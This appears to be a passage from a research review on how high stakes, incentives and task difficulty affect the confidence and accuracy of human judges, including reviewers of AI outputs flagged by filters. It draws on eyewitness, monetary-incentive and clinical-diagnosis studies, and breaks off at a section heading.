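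Both the harm and the benefit look less impressive beside a much larger set of experiments. In *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity*, Hall, Blanch and colleagues (2009) reported 11 experiments in which 1,369 students had to work out people's feelings, status or personality, or recall how they had looked and what they had said. The researchers motivated some of the students by offering prizes of up to $100, telling them that the skill was a sign of intelligence, or urging them to remember as much as they could. On tests that involved nonverbal cues such as faces and gestures, the gender-neutral forms of motivation had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Only one of the 37 comparisons between motivated and unmotivated students was statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

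Motivation did help students remember what someone had said in an interview, with a small but statistically significant average effect of 0.32 standard deviations. Hall and colleagues suggest that people know how to concentrate on words, but read faces and gestures largely automatically and may do no better, or even worse, when they think about it. Telling reviewers that a case is serious may therefore help them check a long output line by line against a specification, but is less likely to help them sense whether a user means harm.

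Hall and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies in which people judged nonverbal cues for money. The incentive lowered accuracy in Porter and colleagues' experiment and made no significant difference in five other studies. The more recent *Lie to my face* likewise found that money did not make people better at detecting lies, but the incentive always came in the later part of the experiment, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. Porter and colleagues' result is therefore unusual. Hall and colleagues concede that their own incentives may have been too weak, and suggest telling participants that something important depends on their performance, which eyewitness researchers have done.

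### Witnesses who believed the crime was real

In Foster, Libkuman and colleagues' *Consequentiality and Eyewitness Person Identification* (1994), 353 students watched a silent video of a man robbing a bank with a pistol. The robbery was simulated, but half of the students heard that it was real, that a man would soon go on trial for it and that no witness could positively identify him. The experimenter warned this half that "what you do may, ultimately, affect real lives". All the students then looked at six photographs, picked out the robber or marked "not present", and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were.

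Believing that the robbery was real made no overall difference to accuracy. When the robber was in the lineup, 52% of the students answered correctly, compared with 20% when he was not. The belief also had no detectable effect on confidence when the robber was in the lineup. When he was absent, students who thought the case was real were slightly less confident, averaging 4.44 compared with 4.80. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost 6% of the time. This comparison is also flawed because one of the men in the lineup was looking away from the camera, and 87% of the students who picked anyone picked him.

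This experiment was fairly large, with 353 students, but it could still have missed a moderate effect. For the lineup that included the robber, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was about 15 percentage points. Men were somewhat more likely to pick out the robber when they believed the case was real, while women were not, but that result is based on 63 men. It's also unclear how many students believed the story.

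Foster and colleagues also varied what they told students about the lineup, which matters for escalation. They told some students that they believed the robber was in it, and told the others that he might or might not be. The first group picked someone more often and was more confident. Average confidence was 5.02 instead of 4.53 when the robber was there, and 4.86 instead of 4.39 when he wasn't. The hint raised confidence by about half a point whether or not it was true, but a warning about the consequences did not raise it.

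A "high risk" label often combines a hint about the right answer with a warning that the judgment is important, so any rise in a reviewer's confidence may come from the hint.

Earlier researchers had staged minor incidents in front of people and let some of them believe that the incident was real. Foster and colleagues reviewed six comparisons from this work. Witnesses who thought the incident was real were more accurate in four and less accurate in two, a split that could easily have arisen by chance. There was little sign of a difference in confidence. Foster and colleagues suspected that the incidents had been too trivial, and had chosen an armed robbery for that reason.

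Two other staged crimes they describe did produce large effects. In one, people who saw a thief take a calculator worth over $45 identified him more accurately than people who saw him take cigarettes worth about $1.49. The item's value may have affected how closely they watched, which would not help a reviewer who learns that a case is serious only when the file arrives. In the other, which involved vandalism, 83% of witnesses tried to identify the culprit when they expected him to face a severe punishment, compared with 26% when they expected a trivial one. These witnesses seem to have been much more willing to pick someone when more depended on it, even though an innocent person would also have had more to lose.

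The most realistic experiments come from California State University, Los Angeles. Researchers there stage a theft and then show the witness a single suspect instead of a lineup, a procedure called a *showup*. Some witnesses believe they are helping with a real police investigation, and others know it is research. Cal State LA's *The Field-Simulation Paradigm* reports nearly 3,000 participants since 2012. One of these experiments, *Witnesses Perform Differently When They Think It's Real* (Owen, Cedre and colleagues, 2017), compared 563 witnesses in showups run by either the police or a researcher. The witnesses who dealt with the police were more likely to identify the suspect, took substantially longer to do so and were more confident.

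Police Chief Magazine's *Testing a Modified Procedure for Conducting Showups with Eyewitnesses* reports that the pressure of a seemingly real case greatly increased the risk of mistaken identification. In *Comparing witness performance in the field versus the lab*, Eisen, Ying and colleagues (2022) write that earlier experiments of this kind found witnesses overconfident when they believed the investigation was real, but not under laboratory conditions. That is close to what we would expect if high stakes make reviewers more confident and less accurate, and it comes from a setting in which someone could apparently be arrested.

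A witness who sees the police holding a man also has a reason to think he is guilty. Suppose that, going by her memory of his face alone, he is twice as likely to be the thief as not. If she thinks researchers show her an innocent man half the time, she should be 67% sure that he did it. If she thinks the police detain the right man four times out of five, her odds are 2 × 4 = 8 to 1, and she should be 89% sure, which is 22 points higher although she remembers nothing more. But in the experiment the researchers decide how often the suspect is innocent, and if they used an innocent man half the time, she will be overconfident even though her reasoning was sensible.

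It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra confidence in these showups came from the stakes and how much from trust in the police. Foster and colleagues varied the hint and the consequences separately, and only the hint raised confidence, which suggests that trust mattered more. But their students were watching a video and had been given a cover story, so they may well have felt the consequences less than witnesses talking to a police officer.

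### Following other people, or an AI, into a mistake

Witnesses may take the police's word because they have little else to go on. Something similar happened in the two experiments in Baron, Vandello and Brunsman's *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (1996), which studied when people go along with a group that is wrong. Each participant saw a photograph of one person and then had to find that person in a lineup of four. Two people working for the researchers posed as participants and answered first. On the 26 trials that counted, both gave the same wrong answer.

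*The Importance of the Task* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate participants would receive $20. They told the others that it was only a pilot study. On easy trials, people saw the first photograph for five seconds and the lineup for ten. On hard trials, they saw the photograph for half a second and the lineup for one second.

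People who thought the task was important gave the group's wrong answer less often than the others when the task was easy, and more often when it was hard. In the second experiment, people again conformed more on hard trials when accuracy mattered more. Higher stakes seem to have made people rely more on whatever they took to be the best evidence, which was what they saw themselves on easy trials and the answer two colleagues agreed on in hard ones. Brett Pelham and Efrat Neter likewise argued in 1995 that the effect of motivation on a judgment depends on how hard the judgment is.

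Relying on two colleagues who agree is usually sensible, and it was a mistake here only because the researchers had arranged for them to be wrong. The main weakness of these experiments is that they don't show how often making a case more important would cause errors when colleagues are mostly right. The conformity score also doesn't measure how sure people were. But the experiments identify a risk for escalation, because a reviewer who cannot judge an output for herself may defer to the filter most when the case is most serious.

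Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested something close to this with an AI adviser. He asked 52 people to judge from made-up "X-rays" whether creatures built from blocks had a disease. He told about half of them that the disease was life-threatening and required invasive treatment, and that they could earn a £4.50 bonus if they were accurate enough. He told the others that the disease was mild and that their bonus was £1.50. Everyone judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them.

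Higher stakes did not make people more accurate, with or without the AI. When they had the AI's help, people with more at stake took longer but made more mistakes on the images where the AI was wrong. Johnson did not measure confidence in the diagnoses.

His estimates suggest that extra time made almost no difference to people in the high-stakes group, although he describes them as deferring more and more to wrong advice the longer they took. He looked at cases in which a person had been right alone and the AI then gave wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds of sticking with the right answer by 3.09. For the high-stakes group, this figure has to be multiplied by 0.32, which gives 0.99, or almost no change in the odds.

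The experiment has other limits. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the frightening description may not have made the task feel more important. The high-stakes group also needed 90% accuracy to earn the full bonus, while the other group needed only 75%, so the groups differed in their accuracy target as well as in the stakes.

A much larger experiment points the other way. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 812 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Half of them could ask an AI for advice, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked questions the AI got wrong. Half of the people with access to the AI, and half of those without it, earned ten cents for each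 correct answer and lost ten cents for each incorrect one.

Among people without AI advice, the money raised both average confidence, from 29.6 to 37.7, and accuracy, from 28% to 33%. If the confidence scores are read as percentages, confidence rose by about eight points and accuracy by about six, a difference well within the margin of error.

Among people who could ask the AI, putting money at stake raised accuracy from 10% to 17% but hardly changed confidence (75.9 without money and 73.5 with it). They were still overconfident by about 57 points, down from 66. They probably did better because the money made them a little less inclined to ask the AI. Access to the AI affected confidence far more than the stakes did, raising average confidence by 46 points when no money was at stake.

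In a follow-up with 843 people, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the money before every question. This time money did not improve accuracy among people without AI advice (28% without money and 27% with it), but it made them decline to answer more often (32% of the time without money and 41% with it). Among people with AI advice, money again raised accuracy, from 11% to 16%. The researchers did not ask about confidence in the follow-up, so the evidence that money raised confidence comes from one experiment.

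These participants could protect themselves by choosing not to consult the AI or by saying "I don't know". Johnson's participants could do neither, because they saw the AI's advice on every image and had to choose a diagnosis. Many reviewers are in the same position as Johnson's participants, since they see the filter's alarm with the case and the form gives them only two choices.

### What separates the results

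Only a few of these experiments have results for both confidence and the quality of judgments. The table shows how both changed as the stakes rose.

| Experiment | What people had at stake | Confidence | Quality of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieber, 40 students | Their own exam result | Up | Less accurate about their own knowledge |
| Porter and colleagues, 151 people | Money and a reputation for skill | Up | Accuracy down, 60% to 46% |
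| Foster and colleagues, 353 students | A stranger's trial | Level or slightly down | No overall change in accuracy |
| Owen and colleagues, 563 witnesses | A stranger's arrest | Up | More identifications of the suspect |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, without AI advice | Ten cents a question | Up, 29.6 to 37.7 | Accuracy up, 28% to 33% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, with wrong AI advice | Ten cents a question | Level | Accuracy up, 10% to 17% |

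Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. The bank robber was hard to identify and the film questions were harder still, yet accuracy did not fall in either experiment. The worst results seem to have come from hard tasks that also offered a tempting but misleading clue. In Baron and colleagues' experiments the clue was two people who agreed with each other, and in Johnson's it was a mistaken AI. For Porter's participants it may have been a nervous manner. People who can't solve a problem directly will look for clues, and will look harder if the answer matters. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants also had a tempting but misleading clue available, but they could choose not to ask for it.

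The type of stake may matter more for confidence. Confidence rose in all three experiments in which people's own money, grades or reputation depended on the answer, except among participants with AI advice, who were already very confident. When a stranger's fate depended on the answer, confidence rose only if the police were present, and their presence was itself a hint. This pattern fits Blanton and colleagues' proposal that people become more confident to protect their view of themselves. But there are too few experiments to rely on the pattern, and none varied both types of stake.

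Sample size accounts for the differences between these results about as well as any psychological explanation. The sharpest falls in accuracy come from lie-detection experiments with 66 and 151 people, and the clearest improvement in lie detection from one with 81. Hall and colleagues, with 1,369 students, found almost no effect on reading other people, and Marcoccia and colleagues, with 812 participants, found gains of five to seven points. Small studies can produce large effects in either direction by chance, and journals have tended to prefer striking results. The 14-point drop that Porter and colleagues found is too large to be due to chance in which participants were chosen, but the experiment used only 12 speakers, so the drop could still be due to chance in which liars were chosen. Until someone repeats the experiment with a few hundred speakers, it is weak evidence that high stakes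 generally make people less accurate.

The evidence that stakes can raise confidence is somewhat better because it includes a large experiment as well as small ones, but the extra confidence in the large experiment was mostly justified. A "high risk" label tells reviewers both that a mistake would do harm and that a filter has flagged the output. Researchers could learn more about escalation by telling some reviewers only how much harm a mistake would do and others only that the output was flagged. Foster and colleagues separated the stakes from a hint about the right answer in a similar way more than thirty years ago, using a bank robbery, and found that the hint made people more confident, rather than the stakes.

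## Experiments that paid more for correct judgments

Money lets researchers set the stakes more exactly than a story about a robbery or a deadly disease, which may not convince everyone that their answers matter. Researchers can offer one group a hundred times as much as another for the same correct answer, or let people win a euro on one question and lose a euro on the next. The largest bonuses made people work longer but barely changed their accuracy or confidence. With much smaller sums, confidence usually rose when people could win money, and in most experiments it fell when they could lose it.

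### A month's income for a correct answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer large bonuses. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus. In some sessions, chosen at random, a correct answer could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30). In the others it could earn 13,000 (about $130), more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

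The researchers chose four problems that people often get wrong in a predictable way. One is a short test of reflective thinking. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 shillings, but people often say 10.

The second problem tests whether people neglect base rates. In one version, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

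(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

but most people give a much higher figure. A reviewer faces the same problem when an imperfect filter flags an output and dangerous outputs are rare.

In the third problem, students decided which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with an even number is green on the other side." In the fourth, they estimated quantities, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Before each estimate, they said whether the answer was above or below an arbitrary number. Doing so tends to pull estimates towards that number.

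Students spent 39% longer on each question with the large bonus than with the small one, but they improved little, as the table shows. The last column gives the largest improvement compatible with the data at the 95% level.

| Problem | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective thinking | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
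| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Card rule, about drinking ages in a bar | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the gain in reflective thinking was statistically significant. The arbitrary number affected estimates equally under both bonuses. Estimates rose by about 5 points for every 10-point increase in that number.

Within each group, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of getting it right. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require the right approach, which people don't find just by trying harder. Simple arithmetic is enough to check whether the ball costs 10 shillings, but someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result can spend an hour on the cancer problem without making progress.

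Experts had expected the bonuses to have a much larger effect. Before seeing the results, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with training in experimental economics predicted, on average, that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. If a third of answers were right without a bonus, that would mean 42% with the small bonus and 52% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error of the actual results, and nine in ten of those were too high. Organisations that expect better judgment on serious cases are making the same mistake as these experts.

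At the end of the experiment, students rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 7. Their ratings were almost the same whichever bonus they had been working for. Confidence averaged 6.2 on the card problems, even though only about 36% of those answers were right. That average left little room for higher ratings, but the average of 4.6 on the estimates left more.

Accuracy and confidence both stayed mostly flat as the stakes rose. The evidence on confidence is weaker, because the students rated their confidence after finishing all the questions and earned nothing for rating it accurately. They may have felt more confident while they could still earn the money.

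### Winning or losing a euro

Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, measured confidence while the money was still at stake. In four experiments with 104 people in total, participants saw two striped patches for 0.15 seconds and chose the one with the stronger contrast. After choosing, they learned what was at stake on that question. In the first experiment, they could win €1, lose €1 or neither. They then stated how likely they were to have chosen correctly, from 50% to 100%.

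The researchers used a payment rule that rewards people for stating their true confidence. After the participant states her confidence, a computer draws a random number between 50% and 100%. If her confidence is higher than this number, she wins if her answer was right. If the number is higher, she plays a lottery with that chance of winning. If she wins, she gains a euro or avoids losing one, depending on which was at stake.

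Suppose her true chance of being right is c and she states x. Her chance of winning is

E(x) = (2x − 1)c + (2 − 2x)(1 + x)/2 = 1 − c + 2cx − x²

The first part is the chance that the random number falls below x, multiplied by her chance of being right. The second part is the chance that it falls above x, multiplied by the average chance of winning the lotteries she would then play. The total is highest when x = c. If she is 70% likely to be right and reports 70%, she wins 79% of the time. If she reports 90%, she wins only 75% of the time, because she turns down lotteries with a 70% to 90% chance of winning and relies on an answer with a 70% chance of being right. In general, misstating her confidence lowers her chance of winning by (x − c)².

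The design can distinguish between three explanations. If money makes people more careful, overconfidence should shrink whether they stand to win or lose. If people believe what they would like to be true, confidence should rise in both cases, because they want to be right as much to avoid losing a euro as to win one. Lebreton and colleagues proposed instead that people mistake the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of a possible gain or loss for information about their answer. Confidence should then rise with possible gains and fall with possible losses.

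The results fit this third prediction. In the first experiment, confidence rose by about two percentage points per euro, so people were about four points more confident when they could win a euro than when they could lose one. They were 11 points overconfident even with nothing at stake. Possible gains increased this overconfidence, and possible losses reduced it.

People's confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones better when they could win or lose a euro than when nothing was at stake. The difference was 0.34 on a score in the same units as d′. The table gives the results for all four experiments and for *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, 2022), a smaller follow-up in which people won or lost points inside a brain scanner.

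| Experiment | People | What earned the money | Rise in confidence | Did confidence separate right from wrong answers better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebreton and colleagues, first | 24 | Accurate confidence | 2.06 points per euro | Yes, compared with no money |
| Second, task A | 21 | Accurate confidence | 2.47 per euro | Yes, compared with no money |
| Second, task B | The same 21 | Correct answers | 1.88 per euro | No |
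| Third | 35 | Accurate confidence | 1.02 per euro, plus 4.01 for a gain instead of a loss | No, comparing larger with smaller sums |
| Fourth | 24 | Accurate confidence | 0.79 per euro of gain, 1.22 per euro of loss | No, comparing larger with smaller sums |
| Hoven and colleagues | 32 | Correct answers | 0.78 per 100 points | No |

In task B of the second experiment, the researchers dropped the payment rule and rewarded correct answers instead. Confidence still rose with possible gains and fell with possible losses, so people had not just misunderstood the rule. But the incentives no longer improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A bonus for correct verdicts may therefore bias a reviewer's confidence without making it more informative.

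The third experiment suggests that confidence depends more on whether people stand to win or lose money than on the amount. Replacing a possible loss of 10 cents with a possible gain of 10 cents raised confidence by about 4.2 points. Increasing the possible gain from 10 cents to a euro added less than one point.

These shifts are small, but they do more harm when someone is already overconfident, because the loss grows with the square of the error in confidence. Lebreton and colleagues calculate that the extra confidence from a possible gain of €1 would lower a well-calibrated person's chance of winning by only about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who is already 11 points overconfident, it would lower that chance by another 0.75 points, bringing the total loss from overconfidence to about 2 points.

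Possible losses may have helped by making people think harder about how likely they were to be right, or just by lowering everyone's confidence, which was useful because these people were overconfident. If losses just lower confidence, penalties would make an underconfident judge even more underconfident. The Canadian intelligence analysts were already underconfident on important forecasts, so a penalty for errors could have made their confidence less accurate.

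The effect of losses is also less certain than the effect of gains. In *Time is Confidence*, Taghizadeh Sarabi and Zimmermann (2025) had 24 volunteers judge how long a circle stayed on a screen. On a scale from 1 to 7, median confidence in correct answers was 4.51 when volunteers could win money, 4.09 when nothing was at stake and 4.27 when they could lose money. If anything, possible losses raised confidence slightly.

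In the contrast experiments, people learned the stakes only after choosing a patch, so the money could not affect their accuracy. This makes money's effect on confidence easier to see, but the results cannot show whether higher stakes make judgments worse.

### Judging someone else's answer

A reviewer usually judges whether an AI's answer is right, but the participants in most of these experiments judged their own answers. *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice* (Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations. In the experiment, 200 people saw clouds of moving dots. Half decided which way the dots were moving, and the other half watched a computer decide. Everyone then rated how likely the decision was to be right, and could win £1, lose £1 or neither, depending on how accurate this rating was.

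Possible gains raised confidence and possible losses lowered it in both groups, but the effects were smaller among the people who had watched the computer. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments*, a later preprint from Lebreton's group, reports the same pattern across four experiments, with money biasing people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about things they had not decided.

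A reviewer reading an AI's answer for the first time is in much the same position as the people who watched the computer. Once she gives her verdict, the decision is her own, and the larger bias may apply. It may therefore help to have her estimate the probability that an output is dangerous before she commits to blocking or passing it, though none of these experiments tested that order.

### Paying people to predict their own memory

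Confidence in predictions can rise too. In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) tested whether money improves *judgments of learning*, people's predictions of whether they will remember something. In each of two experiments, about 130 people studied 60 words for three seconds each and estimated their chance of recalling each one. A few minutes later, they wrote down as many as they could.

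All participants earned money for the words they recalled, and half could also win or lose up to five cents on each prediction. The researchers had to reward recall too, because otherwise a participant could have predicted that she would remember only six words, ignored the rest and collected the full payment for accuracy.

Paying people for accurate predictions raised the average prediction from 38% to 50% in the first experiment and from 44% to 53% in the second, but did not detectably change recall in either. People who earned nothing for accuracy were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while those paid for it were overconfident by 14 points in the first experiment and 9 points in the second. Payment made people somewhat better at predicting which words they would remember and which they would forget in the first experiment, but not detectably in the second.

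This is close to the effect that would worry an organisation with human reviewers, since the same people became more confident while their performance stayed flat. But the payment rule could reward extreme predictions over honest ones. A correct prediction earned an amount that rose in a straight line from zero at 50% to five cents at 0% or 100%, and a wrong prediction lost the same amount. Someone with a 60% chance of remembering a word would earn 0.2 cents on average by saying 60%, and a full cent by saying 100%.

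That flaw probably doesn't explain the higher predictions. Someone with a 40% chance of remembering a word would earn most by saying 0%. People recalled fewer than half of the words, so exaggerating to earn more should have lowered the average prediction. Bröder and colleagues think it's more likely that the prospect of a reward put people in an optimistic mood. They cite an earlier experiment in which people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Paying for accuracy made the ranges narrower, so fewer contained the answer, and better mood accounted for part of the change.

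Payment also did not detectably reduce the effect of a misleading cue. In the second experiment, people expected to remember words better when they appeared in larger type, but the type size did not improve their memory. A reviewer may similarly give too much weight to a bright red warning label even when she has a strong incentive to be accurate.

The main exceptions in Bröder and colleagues' review are two studies that paid students for accurately estimating their own results on real exams. Overconfidence fell, but only because the students did better on the exams. More effort can help when people have time to study, but a reviewer working to a deadline usually doesn't have that time.

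A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory may not do so in practice. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, under which the chance of winning a fixed prize falls as a stated probability gets further from the truth. Explaining the incentives made people's answers less honest, and false answers tended towards the middle of the scale. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported that only 15% of people with full information about the incentives consistently told the truth. People were most honest when the researchers gave no numbers about the incentives. An organisation that wants honest confidence ratings might do better to simply ask for them than to attach a complicated bonus.

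### Rewarding catches and punishing misses

Suppose ten outputs in a batch are dangerous. One organisation pays its reviewer, Dana, €1 for each one she catches. Another gives its reviewer, Eli, €10 at the start and takes back €1 for each one he misses. Either reviewer would end up with €7 after catching seven, so the two schemes reward the same behaviour. Because neither scheme penalises false alarms, both reward blocking everything, which gives Dana and Eli a reason to lower their decision thresholds.

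Dana's and Eli's confidence may still err in opposite directions. In Lebreton and colleagues' third experiment, people were about six percentage points more confident when they could win a euro than when they could lose one. If a similar difference applied here, Dana might say she was 86% sure of a verdict when Eli, with the same evidence, said 80%. If the verdict had an 83% chance of being right, Dana would be three points overconfident and Eli three points underconfident. Their manager could easily conclude that Dana had seen something Eli had missed.

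The comparison is inexact because participants in that experiment could win or lose the same amount whichever patch they chose, while Dana earns money only for catching dangerous outputs. Some of Locke and colleagues' participants felt surer of whichever answer paid more, so Dana's extra confidence might appear mostly in her "dangerous" verdicts, where it would be hardest to distinguish from real evidence of danger.

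Experiments with small payments can help predict the direction of these errors, but not their size. If confidence kept rising by two points per euro, a €20 bonus would raise it by 40 points, which is implausible. When Enke and colleagues multiplied a bonus by 100, confidence hardly changed, although they measured it later and did not test losses. The stakes in the contrast experiments also changed from one question to the next, which may have made them more noticeable than a reviewer's standing bonus.

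If larger stakes work the same way as the payments in these experiments, their effect will depend largely on whether a reviewer sees a serious case as a chance to succeed or a chance to fail. A "high risk" label is a warning about harm and seldom comes with the promise of a reward. Most of the experiments suggest that such a label should make her less sure of her verdict, unless she also expects praise for catching something dangerous.

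## Test cases given to doctors, police and security officials

Most of the people in these experiments were students or volunteers doing tasks they had never trained for. An organisation that escalates a dangerous output will usually choose a reviewer who knows the subject, and may expect her to notice when a case is too hard for her. Researchers have tested whether professionals notice this by giving them cases with known answers, such as a written description of a patient whose diagnosis has been confirmed. These studies rarely vary the stakes, but they can show whether professionals become less confident as cases get harder.

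### Four patients on a web page

In a study published in 2013, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

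The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones. That drop was unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers thought it was probably too small to matter in practice. On a percentage scale, accuracy fell by about 50 points and confidence by 8. Confidence also fell far less than accuracy in Dorst's quiz about cities.

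A rating out of 10 is not quite a probability, and a physician who chooses 6 may just mean "fairly sure". Still, 6.4 seems too high on any reading for someone who is right about one time in seventeen. A bigger limitation is that the experiment included only two harder cases. An illness that 94% of internists miss probably looks like some other illness. The experiment shows that confidence can far exceed accuracy on such cases, but two patients are too few to show how overconfident internists are on hard cases in general.

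Before the definitive results arrived, the researchers also asked the physicians what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference material. Higher confidence went with fewer requests for tests. The physicians requested reference material more often on harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But if reviewers decide for themselves when to ask for help, and their confidence barely drops on harder cases, they will often not ask when they most need it.

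Other studies of diagnosis had more mixed results. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy. Clinicians working on written cases tended to be overconfident, especially when the cases were complex, while the underconfident groups included medical trainees. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and more than half had fewer than 100 participants. Findings on confidence and asking for help were also mixed. Less confident American hospital doctors ordered more tests, but in another study more confident doctors made more referrals to specialists.

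Aiyer and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study they cite, extra facts with no diagnostic value raised clinicians' confidence, much as Lisa's taste in old films did for the students in Gill and colleagues' experiment. In another, a false patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis, while their confidence stayed fairly high.

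Organisations tend to give their most serious cases to their most experienced people, and those cases tend to come with the thickest files. Experience and thicker files could both make a reviewer more confident without making her more accurate. This could look like an effect of high stakes even if knowing that the case was serious had no effect on her.

### How difficulty imitates stakes

Nobody told the internists that the harder cases mattered more. Yet if a hospital had labeled only the two harder cases "high risk", its records would show 58 points of overconfidence on the labeled cases and 17 on the rest.

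Real queues mix easy and hard cases, which makes the cause harder to spot. Suppose an organisation's reviewers perform exactly as the internists did, and labelling a case "routine" or "escalated" has no effect on them. Suppose also that 10% of its routine cases and 50% of its escalated cases are hard.

| Cases | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 72% | 55% | 17 points |
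| Harder | 64% | 6% | 58 points |
| Routine queue, one in ten harder | 71% | 50% | 21 points |
| Escalated queue, half harder | 68% | 31% | 37 points |

Overconfidence is 16 points higher in the escalated queue, even though every reviewer would have given the same answer with the same confidence if the case had arrived as routine. If high stakes made reviewers more confident or less accurate, average confidence on escalated cases would be above 68% or accuracy would be below 31%, the figures expected from difficulty alone.

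Equal average confidence in the two queues is also not evidence that a label has no effect. If reviewers' confidence on escalated cases averaged 68% without the "high risk" label, and the label added three points to each case, the average would be 71% in both queues. A manager comparing only those averages would miss the effect. To detect it, she would need to know how confident reviewers are on the same cases without the label.

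Confidence probably changes so little because people can lower it only if they see some sign that a case is hard. Many hard cases look ordinary, which is often why people get them wrong.

### Nurses and a simulated patient

An experiment with nurses used cases that were hard for this reason. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) asked 63 nursing students and 34 experienced nurses whether each of 25 patients was at risk of a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest. A computerised mannequin and a bedside monitor displayed each patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The cases came from real emergency admissions, so the researchers knew which patients had died, needed resuscitation or gone into intensive or high-dependency care.

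Hospitals often add up points for abnormal vital signs to get an early-warning score. Yang and colleagues called a case difficult if this score did not match what later happened to the patient, and easier if it did. Eight of the 25 cases were difficult. A nurse who followed the score every time and always said she was 68% sure would be right on 17 of the 25 cases (68%), so her calibration over the whole set would be perfect. But she would be 32 points underconfident on the easier cases, where she would always be right, and 68 points overconfident on the difficult ones, where she would always be wrong.

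The real participants showed a milder version of the same pattern. They were underconfident on the easier cases and overconfident on the difficult ones, although they lowered their confidence on those. Some of what looks like poor self-knowledge comes only from sorting the cases by whether sensible evidence happened to mislead.

Students and experienced nurses were equally accurate, at about 74%, but the experienced nurses were more confident, averaging 80 out of 100 compared with the students' 73. The experienced nurses were about seven points overconfident, while the students were one point underconfident. Both groups judged the same patients, so neither difficulty nor stakes can explain the difference in confidence.

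The nurses had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 cases and no time limit on the other 13. The deadline made no overall difference to confidence or accuracy. With the deadline, the nurses were more confident on easier cases and less confident on difficult ones, which would be encouraging for urgent reviews if the deadline were the cause. But they all judged the same 12 patients under the deadline, so the difference may have come from those patients instead.

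*Effect of improving the realism of simulated clinical judgement tasks*, by Yang, Thompson and Bland, compared cases written on paper with cases using a mannequin in a hospital room, which presumably feel more serious. The 97 participants were less accurate and less confident with the mannequin. They were no better calibrated, and no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The change in overconfidence was close to statistically significant (P = 0.06), so realism may still have affected it.

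If realism makes a judgment feel weightier, the fall in accuracy is consistent with the claim about high stakes, but confidence fell too. The order of the tasks could also have affected the results. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016) describes what seems to be the same group of 97, and reports that everyone judged all 25 patients on paper first and then the same 25 in the simulation. Practice should have improved the second set of judgments, while tiredness could have made them worse. The participants also only judged the risk and did not treat anyone, so a mistake had no consequences even within the simulation.

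Yang and Thompson also found that participants gave a patient's temperature about three times as much weight as it deserved, both on paper and with the more lifelike mannequin, and gave too little weight to consciousness and breathing rate. The drop in confidence and accuracy matters for the rest of the medical evidence because 57% of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed used written cases. Clinicians at work may be less confident and less accurate than these studies suggest.

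### Changing how serious the disease is

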